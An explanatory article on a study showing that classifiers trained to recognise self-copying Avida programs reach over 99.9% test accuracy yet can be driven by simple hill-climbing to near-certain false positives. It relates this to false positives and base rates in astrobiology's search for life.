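# False Positives When AI Is Used to Search for Alien Life

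## What the study tested and the terms needed to follow it

In the search for life beyond Earth, a false positive is a non-living sample that a test classifies as life. Astrobiologists have begun to build such tests with machine learning. *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026), a study by two researchers at Michigan State University, shows that such a test can seem accurate and still fail badly. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories, to separate computer programs that can copy themselves from programs that cannot. It was right more than 99.9% of the time on fresh examples. The researchers then took arbitrary strings of instructions, changed them one instruction at a time and kept every change that raised the classifier's score for "self-copying". Within about 150 tries the score reached practically 100%,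 but none of the resulting programs could copy itself.

The study's samples were strings of nine computer instructions, not rock, gas or instrument readings. The strings are from Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Cooper (2026) recounts in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* that Adami devised Avida in 1993. Gupta and Adami used these strings because they could check each of the classifier's results against the correct answer. Adami and a colleague had earlier searched through every possible Avida program of this length and catalogued which were alive and which were not. No one can run the same check on alien chemistry, because no such catalogue exists for the universe.

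Gupta is a doctoral student in computer science, and Adami is a professor of microbiology and of physics. Their paper, *Can AI Detect Life?*, first appeared as a preprint on 13 April 2026 and was revised on 22 June, according to an Astrobiology.com notice of the same title (Cowing, 2026). It drew public attention in July, through a university release, *It’s disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens* (Smith, 2026), and press stories such as Popular Science's *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life*, a headline much broader than the nine-instruction programs studied. The talk was scheduled for the first morning of the Artificial Life conference in Waterloo, Canada, on 17–21 August, in a session named "What is Life?", according to the provisional timetable, *ALIFE2026 Program* (ALIFE 2026, 2026).

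### Why astrobiologists want machine learning

A biosignature is a measurable feature that counts as evidence of past or present life. *Deciphering Biosignatures in Planetary Contexts* (Chan, Hinman and colleagues, 2019) adds that a biosignature is useful only to the extent that non-living processes are unlikely to have produced it.

Single molecules do poorly by that standard. Living things use amino acids to build proteins, but amino acids also turn up in meteorites, in asteroids and in laboratory simulations of lifeless chemistry, as Yoffe, Klenner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Molecular diversity as a biosignature*. *Enhancing Mars Life Explorer (MLE) with True Agnostic Life Detection Capabilities* (2025), a design study for a Mars drilling mission, raises the same problem with all of the mission's target molecules, including fatty acids.

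Finer tests for life look at the handedness of amino acids and at isotope ratios. Many amino acids come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Life on Earth makes almost only the left-handed ones, while non-living chemistry makes both in equal amounts. Life also tends to favour some isotopes of an element over others. Yoffe and colleagues consider both signals fragile because the imbalance between left and right fades with time, other processes can obscure the isotope ratios, and either signal would be hard for a lander to measure precisely enough.

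Researchers have turned to patterns across many molecules at once. Abiotic processes, those that work without life, tend to make a lot of the lightest, simplest amino acids, especially glycine and alanine, because adding each extra carbon atom takes energy. Cells use energy to make complex amino acids in whatever proportions they need. When Yoffe and colleagues compared samples ranging from microbial cultures to asteroid grains, the biotic ones (those that living things had produced) had more even mixtures of amino acids. Their mixtures of fatty acids were less even, because cells use a few chain lengths for their membranes while abiotic processes spread their output over many. The pattern that suggests life therefore depends on the kind of molecule, and some old or overheated biological samples drift towards the abiotic pattern as their molecules break down.

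Yoffe and colleagues could describe their pattern in a sentence or two, but other instruments produce data that nobody can survey by eye. In pyrolysis-gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (py-GC-MS), a device heats a sample, separates the vapours and weighs their fragments, producing a long table of signal strengths. One classifier that researchers have applied to such data from ancient rocks takes in 8,149 numbers per sample, by Gupta and Adami's count. Each number is a dimension along which two samples can differ. Machine learning is good at finding combinations of features that separate one group from another across so many dimensions, and Scharf (2026), in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, rests much of his case for machine learning on this fit between the method and the data.

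The other reason to use AI is distance. When the two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976, a signal took some 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, but the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground lasted only about seven, so the landers had to land without help from Earth. The rovers Curiosity and Perseverance now choose some of their rock targets on their own, though they follow fixed rules that scientists set in advance. Scharf, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects machine-learning systems to follow up findings on the spot, which would matter most beyond the inner solar system.

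Probes far from Earth can also send back only limited data. *Autonomous CE Mass‐Spectra Examination for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor* describes software for a mass spectrometer meant for moons such as Europa and Enceladus. The instrument would produce far more data than the probe could transmit, so the software picks out the peaks, compresses the results by up to a thousandfold and ranks the observations by likely scientific value. It influences which measurements people see, but doesn't decide whether they are evidence of life. Adami worries about the next step, a sensor on a Mars rover that has to judge hints of life by itself before any sample comes back to Earth.

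### Looking for life with one example of it

Aliens may not use amino acids, so researchers are interested in agnostic biosignatures, which are meant to work without assuming that alien life shares Earth's biochemistry. NASA's *Agnostic Biosignatures and the Path to Life as We Don’t Know It* reports a five-year, $7 million grant to a laboratory devoted to them.

One proposal, from Likavčan (2026) in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, is to measure how complex a model must be to reproduce the statistics of a distant planet's changing light, on the idea that a living planet gives a more complex record. Another, from Goyal and Tikhonov (2025) in *Energy-ordered resource stratification as an agnostic signature of life*, is to look for chemicals layered in order of energy content. In their simulations, competing organisms create these layers by using up the most energy-rich chemicals nearest the source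 and leaving poorer ones to sink deeper. There is no reason to expect non-living reactions to produce that order.

Goyal and Tikhonov acknowledge that every candidate biosignature is inspired by life on Earth, that every proposal must assume something about what life does, and that truly agnostic signatures may not exist. They also note that no measurable signature is known to follow from self-replication alone. Scharf adds that no theory of what life is has been generally accepted yet.

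With enough samples labeled "biotic" and "abiotic", a machine learning program can find a boundary between them without anyone having to define life. This seems to offer a way around the missing theory, but every biotic training sample so far has come from Earth, and a million more from Earth would still represent only one biology. Yoffe and colleagues had abiotic samples from beyond Earth, including meteorites and material from the asteroids Ryugu and Bennu. Still, a few dozen bodies represent little of the chemistry of other worlds, and Scharf describes astrobiology's datasets as modest beside those of many other fields.

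### Terms for judging a classifier

Adami used apples and bananas to explain the difficulty to Cooper, and the example here extends his. Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of apples labeled "fruit" and photographs of shoes and chairs labeled "not fruit". Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels, without anyone specifying what fruit looks like.

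The classifier gives each new photograph a score from 0 to 1 for "fruit". This score is its confidence, which is not necessarily a probability, though people often read 0.99 as "a 99% chance that this is fruit". There are only two categories, and their scores add up to 1. Because there is no third label, a photograph that resembles neither apples nor furniture still gets one of the two.

To measure how well the classifier works, its maker tries it on labelled photographs kept out of training, called the held-out test set. Suppose this set contains 100 apples and 100 other objects, and the classifier labels all the apples "fruit" but also two of the shoes. It got 198 out of 200 right, so its accuracy is 99%. The test detects a classifier that has merely memorised its training photographs. But the test and training photographs came from the same collection, so the 99% was measured only on the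 kinds of objects in that collection.

Those two shoes are false positives. Precision is the share of "fruit" labels that are correct, here 100 out of 102, or 98%. Unlike the classifier's error rate on shoes, precision depends on how common apples are. If the same classifier sorts 10,000 objects in a warehouse, only ten of them apples, and still mislabels 2% of everything else, it will report about 200 false fruits alongside the ten real ones, and its precision will drop below 5%. The same problem arises if life is rare among the samples a mission collects, even if the classifier performed well in the laboratory.

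*The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) separates three ways a "life" verdict can arise: life made the signal, something non-living made the same signal, or the detector erred. Mistaking a wax apple for a real one is like the second case, and mistaking a shoe for an apple is like the third. The paper assumes a detector that never errs, to study the non-living look-alikes alone. Gupta and Adami study the detector's errors instead. They know which Avida programs can copy themselves, so every false positive they find is the classifier's own error.

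A banana is out-of-distribution for this classifier, meaning that it is unlike the training examples. Adami argues that the program may well get it wrong, although any child would call it fruit. In a search for alien life, that kind of mistake would be a missed discovery. A false positive requires an unfamiliar object that is *not* fruit, such as a red glass bauble, which is round and shiny like an apple. Since training never required the classifier to tell apples from baubles, it may score the bauble at 0.99. The held-out test would not have revealed this problem because it included no baubles.

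Gupta and Adami expect samples from other worlds to differ from the data used to train a classifier. Adami told Cooper that classifiers work well when new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which nobody can guarantee with extraterrestrial life. Their concern is reasonable, but it doesn't yet establish how often a classifier would be confidently wrong about a real sample, since the Avida researchers found such errors by searching for them.

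### The premise about chains

Gupta and Adami use computer programs to represent molecules. They base this on an assumption from Adami's earlier work that all life anywhere must encode information in unbranched heteropolymers. A polymer is a chain of small linked units. A heteropolymer has several kinds of unit, so their order can carry information, as the order of the four bases does in DNA. An unbranched chain is a single line of units that can be read from end to end. If the assumption holds, an Avida program, which is a chain of nine units from an alphabet of 26 instructions, is a fair stand-in for a genetic molecule. A self-copying program then represents a living molecule, and a non-copying program represents a non-living one.

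The idea has some support outside the study. *Enhancing Mars Life Explorer* lists alien genetic polymers among the things a Mars mission should be able to detect. NASA's working definition of life, which Likavčan quotes, is less restrictive. It describes life as a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution, which requires inheritance but doesn't require inherited information to be stored in a chain. Adami made a milder claim in the university release, that encoding information is one of several good indicators of life. The direct evidence for the idea comes from life on Earth, the only biology we know, which is also why the training data is so limited.

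Gupta and Adami concede that "[w]eakening any of these assumptions weakens the conclusions we reach," though they think some of the lessons may apply more widely. That seems right. The classifier's failure on nine-instruction strings stands whatever aliens are made of, but the premise is needed to conclude anything from that failure about detecting life. If some organisms kept their inheritance in, say, the proportions of a chemical mixture, we would learn little about them from a test on strings. Even if the premise is true, applying the result to the instruments in question takes a further step, because they record spectra rather than the order of units in a chain.

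## The Avida experiment: training a detector of digital life and fooling it

### How an Avida program copies itself

Avida runs every program on a simulated processor, which keeps code that can mutate and spread from escaping onto real computers. The processor has three registers that each hold a number, and a set of markers that point to places in memory. One marker points to the next instruction to execute. The read-head points to the next instruction to copy, the write-head points to where the copy will go, and the flow-head marks a spot the program can jump back to.

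Programs for this processor use a language of 26 instructions, one for each letter of the alphabet, so a program looks like wvvfgxgb. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) lists what each letter does. Many are simple operations, such as s, which adds two registers together, and m, which raises a register by one. The letters a, b and c do nothing alone, but they can set which register the instruction before them works on. Only three instructions deal directly with reproduction. w reserves memory for an offspring, v copies one instruction from the read-head to the write-head and moves both heads forward, and x splits off the finished offspring.

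A program also has to use these three letters at the right moments. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, traced self-copying programs of 15 instructions as they ran and found that all of them followed the same four steps. The program reserves blank memory. It moves the read-head and the write-head one program-length apart, so that the parent's first instruction is copied to the start of the offspring. It repeats v until it has copied everything, and then it divides.

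Separating the read-head from the write-head is the difficult step, and the programs did it in two main ways. Those containing the letters fg ran a copying loop until both heads had reached the end of the parent, then sent the read-head back to the beginning and ran the loop again. Those containing hc put the program's length into a register and moved the write-head forward by that distance. Most of the hc programs had no separate loop. Since an Avida program is circular, execution returned to the start after reaching the end, and the same v could copy another instruction on each pass.

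The steps depend on each other so closely that a single wrong letter can ruin the whole process. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, concluded that in general the only way to tell whether a program will replicate is to run it. They suspect that the difficulty resembles the halting problem in computer science, which is that no general method can tell in advance whether a program will ever stop.

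Their own test required a program to divide before it had executed 20 times as many instructions as it contained, and required its offspring to be able to reproduce as well. Many programs met the first requirement but split into two programs that could do nothing further. A program that met both counted as a replicator, even if its copies differed from it, as long as the colony kept growing. A microbiologist would judge bacteria in a dish of nutrients the same way.

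### The complete list of replicators

Researchers usually wrote the programs that start an Avida experiment by hand because they assumed replicators were too rare to arise by chance. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, found 58 replicators among a billion random strings of 15 instructions. They also tested every possible string of five instructions (about 12 million) and six (about 309 million), and found none. C G and colleagues then tested every string of seven instructions (some 8 billion), again finding none, and every string of eight (209 billion), finding 914. All 914 contained the instructions v, w and x.

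The list that Gupta and Adami used comes from an exhaustive search of strings of nine instructions. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, tested all 26⁹ strings, about 5.43 trillion, and found 36,171 replicators, or about one in 150 million.

*Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* links three months of computing on a thousand machines to the AI test, but the exhaustive search is more likely to have needed that much time. Each machine would have checked roughly 700 programs per second in that search, whereas the main AI experiment needed one small network and fewer than half a million queries (requests for the network's confidence in a string).

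The count also measures how much a program has to get right in order to replicate. C G and Adami convert the fraction of strings that work into a number of instructions:

I = −log₂₆(36,171 ÷ 26⁹) = 9 − log₂₆(36,171) ≈ 9 − 3.2 = 5.8

The logarithm has base 26 because there are 26 possible instructions, so one unit is the information needed to fully specify one position. If only one string of nine instructions replicated, the logarithm would be zero and I would be 9, because every instruction would have to be right. If every string replicated, I would be 0. A value of 5.8 means that replication takes about as much information as fixing nearly six instructions and leaving the other three free. Real replicators don't divide neatly into fixed and free instructions, because which instructions work at one position depends on those at the others. For programs of eight instructions, I is 5.9, so the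 extra instruction hardly changes how much information replication takes.

Replicators also tend to be close to other replicators. Some of the 36,171 are the same circular program with a different starting point, and C G and Adami counted 30,547 after merging these. They form 84 clusters, and within each cluster a series of single changes can turn any replicator into any other without producing a dead program along the way. The largest cluster has 27,753 members. Even so, most single changes are fatal. A string of nine has 225 possible one-letter changes (nine positions, 25 alternatives at each), and only 74 of them leave the most robust replicator viable. The least robust replicator has no viable neighbour.

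The list showed Gupta and Adami which strings could replicate. They could have tested a string by running it in Avida, but the complete list also let them confirm that their examples of non-replicators included no replicators and measure how far any string was from the nearest replicator.

The key applies only to this version of the language. Adami and LaBar point out that if a single letter meant "copy the whole program", replicators would be very easy to find.

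### Training the classifier

Gupta and Adami put 80% of the replicators into a training set, 10% into a validation set for monitoring the training, and 10% into the held-out test set. They then added an equal number of non-replicators to each set, choosing them at random from all the other strings of nine instructions. The training set contained 57,872 strings and the test set 7,236.

The main classifier was a multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it. It turned each instruction into 32 numbers, fed the resulting 288 numbers through a layer of 512 units and another of 256, and produced a single score for how likely the string was to be a replicator. Training took ten passes through the data, though accuracy was close to its final level after a few.

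On the test set, with a threshold of 0.5, the network recognised all 3,618 replicators and wrongly accepted two of the 3,618 non-replicators. Its accuracy was 99.97% and its precision 99.94%. By the usual standards it had solved the problem, but at a rate of two errors per 3,618 random strings, it would make billions of errors across all 5.43 trillion.

The test was easier than it appears from those figures. A replicator needs the letters v, w and x, and only about 2% of random nine-letter strings contain all three. Someone who knew nothing else about Avida could score about 99% by accepting every string with those three letters and rejecting the rest.

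An earlier study of the same 36,171 replicators shows how much a detector's accuracy depends on the choice of non-replicators. In *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, Adami and C G (2021) scored strings by how common each instruction was at its position among known replicators. More elaborate versions used combinations of two, three or four instructions. All the versions distinguished replicators from random non-replicators almost perfectly, even when the statistics came from just 36 replicators.

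The next test used non-replicators that were one change away from being replicators. This time, scores based on single positions overlapped heavily with those of true replicators. The overlap almost disappeared when the scores were based on combinations of four instructions and the statistics came from the full list of replicators, although this meant scoring the same replicators that had supplied the statistics. Near misses are therefore hard to recognise from individual instructions, but combinations contain enough information to distinguish most of them from true replicators.

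Gupta and Adami's network had almost no chance to learn this from its training set, because random strings are very rarely near misses. At most about 8 million of the 5.43 trillion strings are one change away from a replicator. Among the 28,936 non-replicators in the training set, the expected number of such strings is about 0.04, and about four are expected at two changes.

### The fooling search

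Gupta and Adami then looked for non-replicators that the network would accept. They started 26 runs from uniform strings, from aaaaaaaaa to zzzzzzzzz, and another 26 from random strings, and repeated the whole set 30 times. That made 1,560 runs. Each one followed the same procedure:

1. Take a starting string s and query the classifier for p(s), its confidence that s is a replicator.
2. Change one instruction in s to make a new string, s′.
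3. Query the classifier for p(s′).
4. If p(s′) > p(s), replace s with s′. Otherwise throw s′ away and keep s.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 300 queries.

Programmers call this greedy hill climbing because it accepts only changes that increase a score, which here is the classifier's confidence. The search doesn't test whether a string can replicate. The researchers checked that afterwards against the list.

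For example, a run might begin at wwwwwwwww and end at wwwgcxggn, a string that the real search reached repeatedly. The two strings differ in six places. The search might first put an a in the fifth position and discard the change because the confidence falls. It might then put a g in the fourth position, which raises the confidence, and continue from wwwgwwwww. Later, it might put a c in the fifth position, giving wwwgcwwww, and continue until the remaining four letters were in place.

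Most of the 225 possible changes at any step don't help, so the search needs far more queries than accepted changes. *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* reports Adami as saying that about 15 changes are enough to make the classifier perfectly confident. If finding those 15 takes 150 queries, the search rejects about nine in ten proposals.

Average confidence across the runs rose quickly:

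| Queries | Random starts | Uniform starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 75 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Average confidence was 0.997 after 100 queries and rounded to 1.0000 after 150. The university release, by Smith, says the deception is possible "in as few as 150 tries", but 150 is closer to the point by which every run had succeeded. Many runs must have succeeded sooner, since the average was already about 0.8 after 50 queries.

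Gupta said in the release that they could fool the AI 100% of the time, whatever sequence they started with. The results for this network support his claim. In all 1,560 runs, the network was almost fully confident in the highest-scoring string, but none of these strings was a replicator.

The search never found a real replicator, partly because of its acceptance rule. Once a string reached the maximum confidence of 1, no proposal could beat it, so the run stayed there even if the string couldn't replicate. Strings that the network classified as replicators also evidently far outnumbered those that worked.

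### What the fooling strings look like

Separate runs often ended at the same string. From uniform starts, the most common ending was yvwgwcwwb, in 14 of the 780 runs, followed by nfrwfcgbb and wwwgcxggn with 12 each. From random starts, vvwcfwvcv came up 12 times and wwwgcxggn eight times. With trillions of strings available, these repeats could hardly happen by chance, and Gupta and Adami infer that the network's confidence has a limited number of strong peaks. The number can't be very small, though, because no ending accounts for more than 14 of the 780 runs from uniform starts, so those runs must have at least 56 different endings. The runs from random starts must have at least 65, since no ending came up more than 12 times.

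The network's mistakes were crude. The programs yvwgwcwwb and vvwcfwvcv contain no x, so they can't divide. The program wwwgcxggn has no v, so it can't copy instructions, and nfrwfcgbb lacks both letters. Anyone with the instruction table could rule out all four at a glance, without running them or knowing how the heads must line up.

The network had reached 99.97% accuracy without learning that a replicator needs all three letters. It had probably learned to combine many small signs, so that enough familiar letters in familiar places could make up for a missing essential letter. Gupta and Adami similarly conclude that the network had learned what replicators generally look like but not which exact combinations make them work. When they charted which letters appeared at each position, the fooling strings resembled true replicators but did not match them.

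They also counted how many letters they would have to change to turn each fooling string into the nearest replicator. In most cases it was three or four of the nine letters. That is closer than a typical random string, so the search had moved towards the replicators without reaching one. Adding up the neighbours of all 36,171 replicators shows that fewer than 1% of strings can be within three changes of one, and no more than about a third can be within four.

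Gupta and Adami call this region a "shell" around the true replicators. They expect false peaks to lie much further from real ones in larger spaces, as happened in Gupta's earlier work on images.

### Other networks, classifiers and searches

A single network might have had some peculiar weakness, so Gupta and Adami repeated the experiment with other designs. They changed the size of the network and its activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its weighted sum. They also replaced the network with six other types of classifier:

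- Logistic regression gives every letter at every position a fixed weight and adds the weights up.
- A support vector machine (SVM), here in its linear form, also adds up weights, but chooses them to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups.
- A random forest takes the vote of many decision trees, each of which sorts strings by a series of yes-or-no questions.
- XGB also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.
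- A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along the string and keeps the strongest response of each.
- A transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets the network relate every position to every other.

In a third set of trials, the researchers kept the original network and changed the search method. A random walk accepted every change, even if it lowered the network's confidence. A stochastic hill climb accepted only some of the changes that lowered it. Two evolutionary methods each used a population of 30 strings for ten generations. Tournament selection bred from the winners of contests between small groups of strings, while truncation selection bred from the highest-scoring strings in the population.

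The confidence figures below are averages of the highest confidence reached in each run within 300 queries. "True replicators" is the share of runs in which the string with the highest confidence was a replicator.

| Variation | Test accuracy | Confidence, uniform starts | Confidence, random starts | True replicators, uniform starts | True replicators, random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Networks, with greedy search** | | | | | |
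| Original (512 and 256 units) | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Same size, other activation function | 99.93% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| Small (128 and 64 units) | 99.94% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 2.82% | 3.85% |
| Large (1,024 and 512 units) | 99.96% | 92.31% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| **Other classifiers, with greedy search** | | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
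| SVM | 99.90% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 40.76% | 74.53% | 12.69% | 26.03% |
| XGB | 99.94% | 96.64% | 96.64% | 3.08% | 3.59% |
| Convolutional network | 99.97% | 76.55% | 100.00% | 0.51% | 1.03% |
| Transformer | 99.90% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| **Other searches, on the original network** | | | | | |
| Random walk | 99.96% | 28.70% | 19.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
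| Stochastic hill climb | 99.96% | 47.00% | 43.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tournament selection | 99.96% | 75.80% | 87.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Truncation selection | 99.96% | 98.32% | 99.26% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier here, and its failure is the easiest to understand. It adds up a separate weight for the letter at each position, so it can't represent a rule such as "this instruction works only if that one follows it". It still scored 99.96% on the test, which is further evidence that the test required little information about how the instructions work together. It can be fooled by choosing the letter with the highest weight at each of the nine positions. Those nine letters don't necessarily make a working program, and here they evidently didn't.

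The transformer can represent combinations, but the search fooled it just as completely. Being able to learn a rule helps little when the training examples don't require it.

Much of the effect comes from selecting for a high score. Truncation selection, which does this strongly, did nearly as well as the greedy search. The random walk, which did not select for score, did far worse, although some of its runs must have come across a high-scoring string anyway. None of the searches using the original network found a true replicator.

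Adami says in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* that when the AI was 100% confident, the string was never life. That is accurate for the original network but not for every variation. The small network also averaged 100% confidence, and its best string was a real replicator in 22 of the 780 runs from uniform starts and 30 of the 780 from random ones. These numbers are small, but only one string in 150 million replicates, so following the small network's confidence did sometimes help the search find replicators.

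### The classifiers that resisted

Three classifiers resisted being fooled to some extent. Two of them, the large network and the convolutional network, did so only when the search started from uniform strings, which suggests that the search got stuck. The large network's average of 92.31% matches 24/26, the average that would result if two of the 26 uniform strings stayed at zero confidence in all 30 repetitions and every other run succeeded. A string could stay at zero if no single change raised its score, because the greedy search can't make two changes at once.

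Something similar may have happened to the convolutional network, at 76.55%, for perhaps six of the 26 strings. From random starts, both networks assigned full confidence to strings that were almost never replicators. They were no better at recognising life, and changing the starting point was enough to fool them.

The random forest was harder to fool. Its average confidence reached only 41% from uniform starts and 75% from random ones. It also led the search to true replicators much more often than any other classifier did, in 99 of the 780 uniform runs and 203 of the 780 random runs. Held-out accuracy did not predict this advantage. The forest tied for the lowest accuracy, 99.90%, with the SVM and the transformer, both of which the search fooled completely.

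Those 203 successes took at most 234,000 queries, or about 1,150 each. Testing strings at random would take about 150 million tries per replicator on average. Gupta and Adami warn that anyone who used their original network to look for new replicators would spend most of the effort on false peaks. The same kind of search with the random forest would be more than 100,000 times as efficient as random testing, but four-fifths of all replicators were in the training set, probably including many of the ones the forest led to.

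Even so, the forest's confidence was about three times what the results justified. From random starts it averaged 75%, but only 26% of the best strings were replicators. From uniform starts the figures were 41% and 13%. Treating this confidence as a probability would be badly misleading, though less so than with the original network, which was certain and wrong every time.

Part of the forest's resistance may also come from the search method. A decision tree's output changes only when a new letter changes the result of one of its tests, so many single-letter changes will leave the forest's confidence unchanged. The greedy rule accepts only changes that increase confidence, so it could get stuck where a more flexible search would continue. Gupta and Adami tried their other searches only on the original network, so it is unknown how well the forest would resist truncation selection or a few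 thousand queries.

In their discussion, they write that random forests showed "minor resistance" while remaining significantly susceptible. The forests were significantly susceptible, but "minor" understates the resistance of a classifier that kept average confidence below one half from uniform starts and found a real replicator in a quarter of the runs from random starts. This matters somewhat in practice because the classifier with 8,149 inputs that researchers applied to ancient rocks is also a random forest.

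Gupta and Adami conclude that all machine learning methods share the vulnerability, but a footnote limits this to the methods they have tested so far that fit a probability distribution. Their tests of seven types of classifier support the narrower claim much better. All seven assigned unwarranted confidence to strings that could not replicate. The amount of unwarranted confidence varied considerably between classifiers, as did how often the search found a real replicator instead.

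## Whether natural samples would fool the detector too

Gupta and Adami found their false positives by searching for them, whereas natural processes on Mars or Europa don't select rocks and ice for their classifier scores. The false positives show that the detector can be fooled, but predicting whether a mission will be fooled requires knowing how often the detector is wrong about inputs that nobody picked to fool it.

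Adami thinks natural samples would fool the detector often enough to worry about. In the university release, Smith reports that a vast number of sequences could fool the network, and Adami concludes that "the likelihood of encountering such a sequence is substantial." He goes further in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, saying there is "a very great chance" that an AI examining mass-spectrometry samples on a mission could give a positive result for something unrelated to life.

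### The number of fooling strings and their share

Adami is right that the number is vast. Gupta and Adami don't estimate it in their paper, but their test results are enough for a rough calculation. The network wrongly accepted two of 3,618 random non-replicators, which is 0.055%, or about one in 1,800. If the network makes errors at the same rate across all 5.43 trillion strings:

0.00055 × 5.43 trillion ≈ 3 billion false positives

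But the chance of coming across a string that fools the network depends on the share of all strings that do, not just their number. If Avida programs had ten instructions instead of nine, there would be 26 times as many strings. If the share stayed the same, 26 times as many would fool the network, but the chance that a random string did so would still be one in 1,800. Gupta and Adami expect false peaks to outnumber true ones by even more in larger spaces. They may well be right, but we can't infer from that ratio how often a natural sample would land on a false peak.

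At a rate of one in 1,800, testing 50 random strings would give less than a 3% chance of any false alarm. Reaching a 50% chance would take about 1,250 strings. These figures count every string that scores above 0.5, and alarms with near-total confidence may be rarer.

### Why most alarms could still be false

Adami's worry has better support when it comes to how far anyone should trust an alarm. The network accepted every replicator in the test, so suppose that it would accept all 36,171. If it then sorted all 5.43 trillion strings, its precision would be:

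36,171 ÷ (36,171 + 3 billion) ≈ 0.0012%

The detector's precision was 99.94% on a test set where half the strings were replicators. If replicators made up one in 150 million strings, their actual frequency, it would flag about 83,000 false replicators for every real one.

Two errors are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.0067% to 0.20%, or 360 million to 10.8 billion false positives. Precision would be between 0.01% and 0.0003%, so nearly all positives would be false anywhere in that range. For half of them to be correct, the error rate would have to be about one in 150 million. To show this, the researchers would have to run the network on some 450 million random non-replicators without an error. They had a small network and a complete list of replicators, so they could at least have tested a few million strings and estimated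 the error rate much more precisely.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017), a paper on future searches for life around other stars, writes it as:

P(life | data) = P(data | life) × P(life) ÷ [P(data | life) × P(life) + P(data | no life) × (1 − P(life))]

P(life) is the probability of life before the test. P(data | life) is the probability that a living sample would give the observed result, and P(data | no life) is the probability that a non-living one would. For the Avida network, the "data" is simply that the network accepted the string, and the two probabilities are about 1 and 0.00055. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of life by about 1,800. That is strong evidence by most standards, but whether it is enough depends on the odds at the start:

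| Share of strings that are replicators | Share of "replicator" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | 99.94% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% |
| 1 in 150 million (all strings) | 0.0012% |

Nobody knows which row best matches conditions on Mars. The last row describes instructions strung together at random, which has no bearing on how common life is in Martian mud. A mission would also go to the most promising sites it could reach, so 0.0012% isn't a forecast for a space mission. The problem isn't unique to AI either. The same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare, including one a chemist does by hand.

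### When nobody knows the false-positive rate

Researchers can measure P(data | no life) in Avida, but not on another planet. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* includes in this term both non-living processes that produce the same signal and noise in the experiment. A classifier's mistakes would add to this probability.

Gupta and Adami cite Harrison Smith and Cole Mathis (2023), in *Life detection in a universe of false positives*, for the view that false positives are generally likely. Smith and Mathis were writing about life detection in general, not classifiers. They argue that astrobiologists will probably observe something like a mixture of gases out of chemical equilibrium, rather than "a writhing octopus", and that non-living systems can share such features with living ones. Deciding whether life produced the gases takes a theory of what life does and what chemistry does without it, and no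 such theory exists. They illustrate this with a hypothetical "Earth 2.0", a planet much like ours. According to an earlier version of their paper, summarised by Cowing (2022) in *The Futility of Exoplanet Biosignatures*, different processes on a planet's surface can lead to the same atmosphere, so even a good measurement of the atmosphere doesn't identify the process.

In 2020, astronomers reported phosphine in the atmosphere of Venus and knew of no way that a lifeless rocky planet could make it. Researchers still disagree about whether the phosphine is there, but they have since found several ways it could form without life, including a reaction that starts with compounds from volcanoes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Doubts Grow About the Biosignature Approach to Alien-Hunting* (2024). The philosopher Peter Vickers calls the possibility of such overlooked explanations the problem of unconceived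 alternatives. He told Quanta that P(data | no life), the probability of seeing the data if there is no life, is the number "you can't fill in responsibly", since it could be almost anything from zero to one.

Other astrobiologists are less pessimistic. Sarah Rugheimer, who looks for non-living explanations of promising gas mixtures, said she would open very expensive champagne if oxygen, methane, water and carbon dioxide turned up together on an exoplanet. *Life on the Edge* (2025) accepts that exoplanet biosignatures will have a higher risk of false positives than researchers would like, and concentrates on reducing it. Smith and Mathis themselves recommend looking for unambiguous signs of life within the solar system, which is where a lander with a mass spectrometer would go. Unlike a telescope, a lander can test the same sample in several ways, so their argument is strongest for distant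 atmospheres and somewhat weaker for the missions that worry Adami.

David Kipping of Columbia University calculates what this ignorance costs in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*. He imagines a survey that checks each planet for a biosignature and counts the positives. If f is the share of planets where life produces the signal and C is the probability that something non-living produces it, then a planet tests positive with probability:

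1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

Kipping defines strong evidence for life as data more than ten times as probable with life as without it. If astronomers know C exactly, a survey of 25 planets could provide such evidence, and NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would survey about that many. This is possible even if C is as high as 87%, though nearly every planet would then have to test positive. If astronomers know nothing about C, they need at least 10,000 planets, because a high C could explain almost any number of positives.

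A poor detector with a known error rate can be more useful than a good one whose error rate is unknown. The Avida network's error rate is roughly known for random strings, but it may be different for other kinds of string.

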